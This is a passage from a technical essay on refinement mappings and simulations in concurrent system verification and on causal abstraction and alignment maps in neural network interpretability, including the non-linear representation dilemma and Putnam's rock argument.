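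The argument uses determinism only to show that the execution passes through u. With E as the specification, the execution might not pass through u. Suppose we have matched a by going to eb, and L then does c. E has an execution with the trace ac, but it goes through ec.

Backward simulations are no more general than refinements when the specification is deterministic. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if every state of S1 is reachable and S2 is deterministic, any backward simulation from S1 to S2 relates each state of S1 to exactly one state of S2 and is therefore a refinement.

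A specification can be nondeterministic in this sense even if each operation has a definite result. When two additions to a shared queue overlap, the items can end up in either order, which is why the Herlihy and Wing queue needs more than a forward simulation.

### Keeping every possibility open

The subset construction makes any specification deterministic by keeping track of all the states it might be in. For an automaton S2 without internal steps, each state of the new automaton is a nonempty set of states of S2. The start state is the set of all start states of S2. If the current set is U, the action a leads to the set of all states that S2 can reach by doing a in some member of U.

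The construction for E starts with {e0}. The action a leads to {eb, ec}, and b and c each lead from there to {e2}. The result is a copy of L.

The new automaton is deterministic and has the same finite traces as S2, so there is a forward simulation to it from any correct S1. Relating each set to its members gives a backward simulation from the new automaton to S2. Lynch and Vaandrager mention this automaton as another choice for C in the combined result.

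In the display of ten digits, the prophecy variable gave the blank screen 10¹⁰ states, one for each possible list of digits, while the subset construction gives it a single state that contains all the lists. If 3 appears first, the lists that start with another digit drop out and 10⁹ remain. After the tenth digit, only one is left. No step is blocked, because the construction never guesses a digit. Herlihy and Wing used the same idea when they mapped each state of their queue algorithm to a set of lists.

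The drawback is that states become larger and there may be many more of them, since an automaton with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. Infinite sets also cause the same problem as infinitely many guesses. For the automaton that counts down, the start state is the set of all natural numbers, and the action *a* leads back to the same set, so the new automaton can do *a* forever, although the original can't.

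Lynch and Vaandrager also describe forward-backward simulations, a version in which the sets don't have to contain every possibility. Nils Klarlund and Fred Schneider introduced these simulations, which relate states of S1 to nonempty sets of states of S2. Suppose a simulation relates s to U, and S1 takes a step from s to t. The simulation must then relate t to some set V such that S2 can reach each member of V from a member of U while matching the step. It must also relate each start state of S1 to some set that contains only start states of S2. We can use these simulations to prove the same things as a forward simulation followed by a backward one, without constructing an automaton in between.

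### What having the same traces does not preserve

L and E have the same traces, but which one a program uses can affect the outcome. Suppose a is a request and b and c are the two possible answers. The program makes the request and then flips a coin. An opponent who controls the machine's choices wants b to follow heads and c to follow tails. With L, the opponent can succeed every time, because the choice between b and c comes after the coin flip. With E, the choice comes before the flip, so the opponent succeeds only half the time.

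Each of the four combinations of coin and answer is possible with both machines, so no single trace reveals the difference. The difference appears only in the set of traces that one strategy of the opponent can produce. Requirements on sets of traces are called hyperproperties. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Another is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what people without clearance can observe.

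Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, give an example in which replacing a specification with a correct implementation leaks a secret. Three threads share a stack:

- Thread 1 pushes 0, then pops a value into low1.
- Thread 2 pushes 1, then pops a value into low2.
- Thread 3 waits for both pushes to finish, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit.

A scheduler decides when each thread runs, and it should not be able to make low1 or low2 always equal to the secret. No scheduler can do this with an atomic stack, in which each operation happens in a single step. Suppose 0 was pushed before 1. Any pop after thread 3 has read the secret returns 2 or 1, so it can't match a secret of 0. A pop before that point can't depend on the secret.

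Afek and colleagues also designed a stack that stores its elements in an array. To pop a value, a thread first reads how far the array is filled, then searches backwards from there. The scheduler lets both pops read this position and pauses them before thread 3 pushes 2, so neither pop will reach the 2. Once thread 3 has read the secret, the scheduler decides which pop continues first. If the secret is 1, it lets thread 1 take the 1. If the secret is 0, it lets thread 2 take the 1, so that thread 1 gets the 0. In both cases, low1 equals the secret, even though every trace is also possible with the atomic stack.

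#### Strong observational refinement

Attiya and Enea define a stronger form of implementation that excludes such leaks. A scheduler maps the actions so far to the actions that may come next. It is deterministic if it either leaves the next step to the program, which may have several options such as heads and tails, or selects exactly one action of the shared object. S1 strongly observationally refines S2 if, for every program and every deterministic scheduler for the program with S1, some deterministic scheduler for the program with S2 produces the same set of traces of program actions.

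Every hyperproperty that the program satisfies with S2 then also holds with S1. If some scheduler could produce a set of traces with S1 that violated the hyperproperty, another scheduler would produce the same set with S2.

Attiya and Enea prove, for finite traces, that S1 strongly refines S2 if and only if there is a forward simulation from S1 to S2. With a forward simulation, the scheduler for S2 can respond to each step of S1 without information about later steps. With a backward simulation, its response may depend on the result of a coin that the program hasn't flipped yet. So if a proof requires prophecy, the implementation may give an opponent more power than the specification does.

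The Herlihy and Wing queue and the snapshot algorithm have no forward simulations to their atomic specifications. Attiya and Enea recommend less abstract specifications for them, similar to Lamport and Merz's intermediate ones. Each algorithm has a forward simulation to its less abstract specification, so that specification is safer than the atomic one for programs that need hyperproperties.

#### Runs that never answer

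*On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) showed that the equivalence fails when runs can be infinite. Its example is an operation that adds a number to a shared variable and returns the old value. The implementation reads the variable, computes the sum and tries to store it. If another thread has interfered since the read, the store fails and the operation starts again. In the version used in the paper, even a read by another thread counts as interference, so a scheduler can make two threads fail forever by having them read in turn.

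With the atomic specification S2, both operations always finish. There is still a forward simulation, because S2 can match each failed attempt by doing nothing. This doesn't contradict the soundness of forward simulations, because you can't tell from such a trace whether an answer is late or will never come. An endless run of failed attempts has a finite trace with two calls and no answers, and S2 also has this trace because it may not have answered yet.

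Derrick and colleagues therefore add a progress condition. Whenever S2 matches a step by doing nothing, S1 must move to a lower state in an order with no infinite descent, so S2 can't do nothing forever. They prove that this "progressive" forward simulation guarantees strong observational refinement for infinite runs too.

However, the condition is stronger than necessary. *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement* (Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim, 2022) describes an implementation that, after a call, can take any number of internal steps before giving either of two answers, or can run forever. The specification can also run forever, but it loses one of the two answers after its first internal step. It can still imitate the implementation under every scheduler, by waiting if an answer may come and running forever if none will. But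 a progressive simulation doesn't allow the specification to wait indefinitely, and if it takes an internal step instead, it loses an answer that the implementation can still give.

Dongol and colleagues solve this by also allowing S2 to do nothing whenever it could run forever without an external action. They prove that this kind of forward simulation exists if and only if S1 strongly observationally refines S2. If S1 has no endless internal runs, an ordinary forward simulation is enough, as Attiya and Enea had claimed.

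All these results assume that the current state and the next action determine the next state. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (2024) calls such implementations "step-deterministic". This is a weaker requirement than Lynch and Vaandrager's determinism, because different internal actions may still lead to different states. E isn't step-deterministic, since a leads from e0 to two states. The coin example therefore illustrates the problem, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

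## When a map from a neural network to an algorithm must exist

People who verify a system want to know whether its visible behaviour is right. Researchers who study a neural network can usually find that out by running it on many inputs, but they want to know how it arrives at its answers, and in particular whether it follows some simple algorithm. They treat the network as the implementation and the algorithm as the specification, and look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's.

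A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list, mostly by multiplying the numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. The numbers in a layer are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, but nobody decides what the activations between input and output should stand for.

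### A network that computes "and"

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the search for an algorithm with a very small network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its single hidden layer has two neurons, whose activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

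- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is greater than 0.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| true, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The answers match logical "and". The obvious algorithm copies x1 into a variable V1 and x2 into a variable V2, and returns "true" if both are true. We might guess that h1 corresponds to V1 and h2 to V2.

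We learn little about such guesses from ordinary runs. The four inputs produce four different pairs of activations, so a function can map each pair to whatever values V1 and V2 have on that input. We could do the same for any other algorithm that gives the same answers. Researchers therefore also change activations in the middle of a run and see what happens.

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, called the source, and record an activation. We then run it on another input, called the base, but replace that activation with the one from the source. We do the same with the corresponding variable of the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

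Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true), and we exchange V1. In the algorithm, V1 becomes true and V2 stays true, so the answer changes to "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays 0.94. The sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer is still "false", which shows that the guess was wrong.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. V1 has 16 combinations of base and source, and the network fails only on this one, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%.

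Geiger and colleagues then rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, which gives two numbers, y1 and y2, equal to x1 and x2. If we exchange y1 instead of h1, the pair becomes (1, 1). Rotating it forward again gives the activations 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. Every intervention succeeds with y1 as V1 and y2 as V2, so the network does contain both variables, but neither is stored in a single neuron.

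### What the test adds to a refinement mapping

Researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues express this as an equation using a map τ, which translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

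This resembles condition R3, under which each step of S1 maps to a step of S2 or a stuttering step. But a refinement mapping only has to be correct for the states that S1 can reach by itself. No input gives the small network the activations 0.60 and 0.94. We created that state by combining two runs, and the alignment failed there. Causal abstraction requires more, because the map must also hold in states that the network reaches only when we intervene.

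In practice, researchers insert only values that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind. They also usually compare only the final answers, not the variables in between.

### Alignment maps

The rotation in the example is an alignment map, usually written φ, which is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of the same length. We assign separate parts of the new list to the algorithm's variables and may leave some parts unused. To intervene, we apply φ, replace one part with its value from the source, apply the inverse φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network on the resulting activations.

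For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation with distributed alignment search, which starts from an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it in small steps to make the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's more often. They reached 100% IIA on a task in which the network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

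They also reached 100% with a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the part of the activations assigned to this variable could be split into two parts, one for each word, so it held the identities of the words and not the relation between them. A perfect score for a rotation therefore does not always show what the network represents.

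Geiger and colleagues had reason to use rotations, since many researchers believe the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks store each concept along one or a few directions in activation space. But this hypothesis isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction, and there is some evidence against it. For example, one group found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and another found that they arrange numbers in a helix. Someone who expects such encodings may want to allow φ to be any invertible function.

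### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then loses its force. If φ may be any invertible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets these five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
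2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, the rest of the network can produce every possible output. For each output, there are activations that make it strictly more probable than all the others.
4. One can assign a separate neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the order in which the algorithm computes them, and still have at least one unused neuron in each layer.
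5. The network solves the task, so its most probable output is correct for every input.

The theorem requires both the network and the algorithm to give the correct output for every input. It therefore covers only algorithms that compute the same function as the network, although Sutter and colleagues summarize it as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Within that group, a map exists whichever algorithm is chosen. This is still a serious problem, because researchers use causal abstraction to choose among those algorithms.

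The other assumptions are mostly mild. There are countably many possible texts and digital images, but some networks take arbitrary real numbers as inputs. A layer can lose information, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice. The fourth assumption requires only a big enough network.

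### How to build the map

The small network shows how the proof works. A different algorithm for "and" first computes a variable E, which is true if x1 and x2 are equal, and then answers "true" if E and x1 are both true. We can align the network with this algorithm using a φ that assigns each input a number and writes that number in both positions.

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | φ(h1, h2) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
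| false, false | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | true |
| false, true | −0.34, 0.94 | 2, 2 | false |
| true, false | 0.94, 0.34 | 3, 3 | false |
| true, true | 0.60, 1.28 | 4, 4 | true |

The first position stands for E, and the second is unused. To read E, we look up the number in the table.

Now let the base be (true, false) and the source (false, false). The intervention replaces the first 3 with a 1 and gives (1, 3). According to the algorithm, E is now true and x1 is still true, so the answer should be "true". We have not yet defined φ⁻¹ at (1, 3), so we can choose activations that make the network answer "true", such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.

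Interventions can produce twelve mixed pairs like this one. The algorithm predicts "true" for three of them and "false" for nine. We assign each pair its own activations from the infinitely many that make the network output the algorithm's prediction. We then extend φ to all other activations in any way that keeps it invertible. The IIA is now 100%, although the network has no step that compares x1 with x2. We did that comparison ourselves when we filled in the table, and we worked out the algorithm's second step when we chose the values of φ⁻¹.

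The general proof does this layer by layer. In each layer, the inputs and permitted interventions can lead to only countably many activation states. There are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each of these states a different number in every position. A single position then identifies the whole state. By the second assumption, it also identifies the input and any earlier interventions, so one can compute every variable of the algorithm from it. The unused position keeps this information when an intervention overwrites the others.

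An intervention mixes numbers from different runs. The mixture determines the algorithm's answer, and by the third assumption some activations make the network give the same answer. Because the network is continuous, small changes to those activations don't change the answer, so uncountably many activations give it. There are only countably many mixtures, so φ⁻¹ can send each one to activations of its own that no earlier run has used. The second assumption ensures that these cases still have different activations in the next layer, and the construction continues from there.

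The fifth assumption is necessary because applying φ and then φ⁻¹, without changing anything in between, returns the original activations. φ therefore has no effect on an undisturbed run, so the network must already give the right answer.

The proof shows only that a suitable φ exists. Such a φ could be too complicated to learn from examples, and the proof relies on real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. Sutter and colleagues therefore also tried to learn alignment maps in practice.

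### Experiments with equality

Their main task was the one that Geiger and colleagues had used. The input consists of four vectors of four numbers each, and the correct answer is "true" if the statements "the first two vectors are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which answered more than 99% of cases correctly, and compared it with three algorithms:

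- one that computes both equalities and then compares them,
- one that computes only the equality of the first pair as a separate step, and
- one that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step.

The experiments used three kinds of alignment map. The simplest, the identity map, leaves the activations as they are and assigns individual neurons to variables. The linear map can rotate or reflect the activations. The most powerful, a reversible neural network, is non-linear but still easy to invert. The maps were trained on 1,280,000 interventions and tested on 10,000 others.

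The identity map generally did worst. The linear map did well on the two algorithms that use equalities, but its IIA fell sharply in the third layer. The non-linear map's IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Someone using only linear maps might conclude that the network represents the equalities in its early layers and has merged them into an answer by the third.

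The algorithm that copies the first vector reached only about 50% with every kind of map, roughly chance, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. Among 1,280,000 inputs, Sutter and colleagues found no two with the same activations, which suggests that the network had not lost the information. The non-linear map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never got above 55% on them when it was trained on the full set. They conclude that the map was probably too small to represent such a complicated function. Limiting the map's size can therefore exclude some algorithms, even though the theorem excludes none.

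On untrained networks with random weights, the most powerful map reached more than 80% IIA in the best of five runs. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually caught up.

### Experiments with language models

The other main task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The answer is B if the text has the form "A and B … A gave it to", and A if it has the form "A and B … B gave it to".

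Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. For models with random weights, the IIA was 100% at every size. It was lower for the two smallest models after full training, possibly because late training had made their activations so similar that they were hard for the map to distinguish.

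They repeated the test at different points in the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| linear | rises along with the model's own accuracy, and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| non-linear, 4 layers | mostly high, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
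| non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

The IIA with the largest map does not reflect when the model learned the task, but the IIA with the linear map does, as does the size of the map needed for a perfect score.

### How a model that can't do the task gets a high score

The theorem doesn't cover the random and the very small models, because they violate the fifth assumption. To see how they can still score well, suppose we raise the threshold in the small network from 1.8 to 5. The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.88 on its own, so the network always outputs "false" and is wrong when both inputs are true.

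We can still align the network with the algorithm that uses E. We number the inputs as before, and for the three mixed pairs that should give "true", we choose activations that sum to more than 5. All twelve mixed pairs then produce the predicted answer. Of the 16 combinations of base and source, only the one where both are (true, true) fails, because that intervention changes nothing and the network gives its own wrong answer. The IIA is therefore 15/16, although the network is right on only three of the four inputs. If the base and source always differ, the IIA is 100%.

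Something similar can happen in a language model with random weights. Its activations still contain the names and their order, although the model makes no sensible use of them. The alignment map can learn to compute the order from the activations, and the inverse map can then turn the mixed result into activations that happen to make the model output the right name. IIA measures only outputs after an intervention, and the base and source are usually different texts, so it rarely measures what the model would output without the map.

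Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps had also learned part of the task. Comparing the IIA with the accuracy of the undisturbed network is therefore a useful first check. But it can't detect the problem in a network that does solve the task, because the map may be supplying a different algorithm that gives the same answers.

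### Two existence theorems

Abadi and Lamport's 1988 theorem also guarantees that a map exists under mild conditions. Both theorems require the lower-level system to be correct already, and both proofs rely on states that identify everything that has happened so far. Abadi and Lamport use a history variable to record this. A network that keeps all inputs distinct holds the record in its activations, and φ only has to make it available in every position.

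However, the two theorems have opposite consequences, because people want the maps for different reasons. In verification, people use a refinement mapping to prove that S1 implements S2, and the proof doesn't require S1 to work like S2 internally. A guarantee that every correct system has a mapping, given suitable auxiliary variables, makes the method more useful, because without it someone might search for a proof that doesn't exist. Each proof is still worth having, because a mapping exists only if the system is correct, which is what the proof has to establish.

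In interpretability, we want to know which of several algorithms that give the same answers a network uses. Finding a map to one of them is evidence for it only if we would have been less likely to find that map had the network used another. If a map exists for every algorithm, the existence of a map doesn't favour any of them. We can still get evidence from how complicated each map has to be, how hard it is to learn and where it stops working.

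### Putnam's rock

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. His claim implies that a rock runs every program, and he wanted to use it to refute the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

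Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between the states A and B. Gravity and radiation constantly affect the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. Let s1 be the set of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set in the second, and so on up to s7. If we map s1, s3, s5 and s7 to A, and s2, s4 and s6 to B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. We can do the same for any other sequence of states.

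Chalmers replies that the map covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, a system must also make the right transition whenever it is in a given state, however it got there. With slightly different weather, the rock might have gone from s1 to a state that isn't on any list. The automaton may also have states that didn't come up in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Mark Bishop later avoided this objection by defending a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input.

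#### A dial and a record of inputs

But Chalmers then shows how to meet his own objections easily. Suppose the system contains a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at its setting. For an automaton without inputs, let the dial setting stand for the starting state and the clock for the number of steps since then. Together they determine the automaton's current state, even in runs that never take place. So any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

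Automata with inputs are harder because the next state depends on the input. Chalmers replaces the clock with a record of all inputs so far. We assign a start state to each dial setting, then map each combination of dial setting and record to the state the automaton would reach from that start state after those inputs. If the system also gives the right outputs, it implements the automaton. The record is a history variable, and the map replays the inputs as Lynch and Vaandrager's refinement to a deterministic specification does.

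As a result, a device can implement a prime tester without testing any number. Suppose a program tests whether each input is prime but always outputs 0. A device that always outputs 0 has the same visible behaviour, and if we add a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the program. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way around it as long as an automaton's states have no internal structure.

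#### Independent parts

His solution is to give the states internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The transitions must also be correct when we recombine components from different states, which is the requirement that interchange interventions test.

A simple record of inputs now fails. Suppose each of three components has its own record. The first component's next value usually depends on the other two, but if we have just recombined the parts, its record contains no information about them. Copying all three records into each component at every step solves this, but the system then triples in size each time, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton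 in this way.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues avoids both obstacles. An alignment map may compute each part of its result from the whole layer, so the parts need not correspond to separate groups of neurons. Chalmers warned that without an independence condition of this kind, his structured automata would be as easy to implement as the unstructured ones. If activations are exact real numbers, each position can identify the entire state without taking up more space, because a real number has infinitely many digits.

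*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two debates. Philosophers had assumed that stricter causal and counterfactual requirements would defeat arguments like Putnam's. The paper calls the theorem "an even stronger triviality argument" because it holds for a definition that already includes such requirements.

Chalmers also thought that his oversized systems should not count as implementations even in principle. He suggested that each transition of the automaton should rest on one uniform causal mechanism instead of a long list of special cases, but left it to others to define this precisely. The map with the numbered inputs is a list of special cases, since we chose a separate value of φ⁻¹ for each mixed pair. Recent proposals to restrict alignment maps can be read as attempts to make his suggestion precise.

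### Restrictions on the map

The definition already includes some restrictions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires that each low-level variable belong to at most one high-level variable, and that every high-level value correspond to some low-level values. These rules don't help if we may first apply an arbitrary φ. The numbered map obeys them, because only the first position stands for E, and some low-level values make E true while others make it false.

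The theory doesn't favour simple maps either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if we rewrite a model with any invertible translation, we can carry its abstractions over to the rewritten version. A rotation and a gigantic lookup table are therefore equally good translations under the theory. Any preference between them has to come from an assumption about how networks store information.

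#### Linear maps

If φ has to be linear, the theorem no longer applies, and the test can fail. For example, no rotation aligns the small network with the algorithm that uses E. Take the base (true, false) and the source (false, false) again. The source's activations are (0, 0), and they stay (0, 0) under any rotation. The intervention therefore sets one coordinate of the rotated base to 0, which can't make the vector longer. The base's activations have length 1, so the new activations have length at most 1. But the network outputs "true" only if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which requires a length of at least 1.27. So the network outputs "false" under every rotation, while the algorithm predicts "true".

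Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, a failed test is ambiguous, because the network may use the algorithm with a non-linear encoding. A test that assumes linear encodings also can't be used to find out whether encodings are linear. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map tracked the model's accuracy best. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't formalize the intuition.

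A linear map can also succeed by finding a feature that only imitates a variable of the algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes such features, which link parts of the network that have no causal connection with the variable. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper derives conditions under which linear maps can find these features, and shows that some do so in practice. Pure rotations were too restrictive for some tasks and missed meaningful representations. More flexible maps, which combine a rotation with a further linear step, made false discoveries more likely. Finding a parasitic feature doesn't prove that the network lacks the real one, which it may encode non-linearly.

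Earlier critics had found a similar effect with distributed alignment search. Intervening on the subspaces it uses can change the network's answer by activating a parallel pathway that is normally idle. Defenders of the method replied that this depends on how one evaluates the results and what one means by a cause.

#### Simple maps

An alternative to forbidding non-linear maps is to measure how complex a map needs to be. This would penalize the lookup tables in the proof but still allow weekdays to be represented as a circle. The Pythia results suggest that this can work, because maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start.

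It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies include testing whether the probe can memorise random labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how briefly it can be described. Sutter and colleagues point out that none of these settled the debate. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma, since simple maps may miss what the network does and complex ones may succeed regardless of what it does.

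A comparison with random networks at least shows when a map is too powerful. If the same kind of map scores 100% on an untrained network, its score on a trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

#### Maps that generalise

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it handles every case individually. Yet the maps learned in their main experiments worked on unseen test examples, even for networks with random weights, so a standard test set is not a strict enough check.

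The result changed when they split the names in the indirect object task so that no name in the test set had appeared in training, and the IIA on the test set was low. The map had learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm works for any two names. A low score is evidence against the map but not necessarily against the algorithm, because another map might have generalized to the new names. A high score would be harder to attribute to fitting alone, since the map would have to predict the effects of interventions on names that weren't used to fit it.

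## Algorithm variables that depend on the network's past

The activations of one layer may not determine all of the algorithm's variables. We solved the same problem for the three-bit clock with a history variable.

In a neural network, the counterpart of a history variable is a record of what happened earlier in the same run. The map can then depend on earlier layers, the activations at earlier words, or the input itself, as well as the current activations. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have used history variables under that name, so the only support for this correspondence comes from the definitions.

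A map that can use the recorded input is always easy to find on undisturbed runs. It can run the algorithm on that input and ignore the activations, as in Chalmers's construction with a dial and a record of inputs.

Interventions are harder because a history variable never affects the system. If we rewrite the record, the network's output stays the same. To change a variable of the algorithm, we have to change the activations, and we can use the record only to decide how to change them.

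### The key-value cache

We first have to decide which parts of a network belong to its current state and which to its past. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of activations at each token's position from the layer below, using the activations at the same position and, through a mechanism called attention, those at earlier positions. Attention uses two lists of numbers from each earlier position. The key determines how much that position counts, and the value is the content passed on. When a model writes a text token by token, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

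Suppose a map reads the activations of layer 5 at the latest position. If we count only these activations as the state, the cache is a record of the past, and a map that also reads the cache uses a history variable. If we count the cache as part of the state, the same map is an ordinary function of the current state. Counting the cache as state fits the definition of a state machine better, because the model's next step depends on it. A history variable must not affect the machine's behavior, but changing the cache can change the model's output.

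The choice of output also matters. The layers above layer 5 read only their own keys and values while computing the next token, so by then the keys and values cached by layers 1 to 5 can no longer affect that token. The model will read them again when it processes the following token.

### A network that stores only a sum

A small example shows what a record can do. An algorithm takes three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1. It computes u = x1 XOR x2 and then outputs u XOR x3. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, so the output is 1 if an odd number of the algorithm's inputs are 1.

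The network has a single hidden neuron, which holds the sum s = x1 + x2 + x3. The network outputs 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even.

| x1, x2, x3 | u | s | s − x3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

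The sum s does not determine u. If s is 1, u may be 1, as for the input (0, 1, 0), or 0, as for (0, 0, 1). The same happens if s is 2. But if we also record x3, then s and x3 together determine u for all eight inputs, because s − x3 equals x1 + x2, and u is 1 exactly when x1 + x2 is 1.

An ordinary interchange intervention copies s from the source to the base. The network then gives the source's answer, which matches the algorithm's prediction only if the base and source have the same x3. They do in 32 of the 64 combinations, so the IIA is 50%. No alignment map can improve on this, because the layer consists of one number and the intervention replaces all of it. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply, since it requires different inputs to produce different activations.

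With the record, we can improve on this by setting s to u′ + x3, where u′ is the value of u on the source and x3 comes from the base.

| u′ | x3 | New s | Network's answer | u′ XOR x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0), then u′ is 1 and we change s from 3 to 2. This changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's prediction is correct for all 64 combinations of base and source.

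However, this success is not evidence that the network computes u. The new s is the sum that the network would compute on the input (u′, 0, x3). Our intervention therefore has the same effect as running the network on that input, and it succeeds because the network gives the right answer there. Because the network adds all three inputs at once, the intervention would succeed just as well for an algorithm that starts with x2 XOR x3, if we recorded x1 instead.

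The answer is u XOR x3, so u is the answer XOR x3. We could compute u from the output and x3, without using s, for any network that solves the task.

If a network instead stores u in one neuron and x3 in another, we can copy the first neuron from the source without knowing anything about the base, and the network combines the new u with the base's x3. In the sum network, we had to look up x3 and do the addition ourselves. So when an intervention relies on a record of the base, it is worth checking whether it does anything that changing the input would not.

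### Why the activations may not reveal a variable

The variable may no longer affect any output. After receiving 3, 5 and 8, for example, MinMax1 keeps the 5 in its set, but none of its later answers depends on it. A network could drop the 5 and still answer correctly. Intervening can't show whether the network has dropped it, because the algorithm predicts that changing this part of the set leaves all answers the same. Any edit that doesn't affect the output passes the test, and so does making no edit. To find out whether the network ever used a variable, we have to intervene before the algorithm uses it for the last time.

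A different problem arises if the network has merged states that the algorithm still has to distinguish. The sum network merges (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so from then on it must treat both inputs alike. If we set u to 1, the algorithm outputs 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. But an edit that depends only on s and the new value of u has the same result for both, so it fails for one of them. Such a pair shows that the network doesn't carry out the rest of the algorithm from this layer, unless the difference is still available to it elsewhere, as it may be in a transformer's cache.

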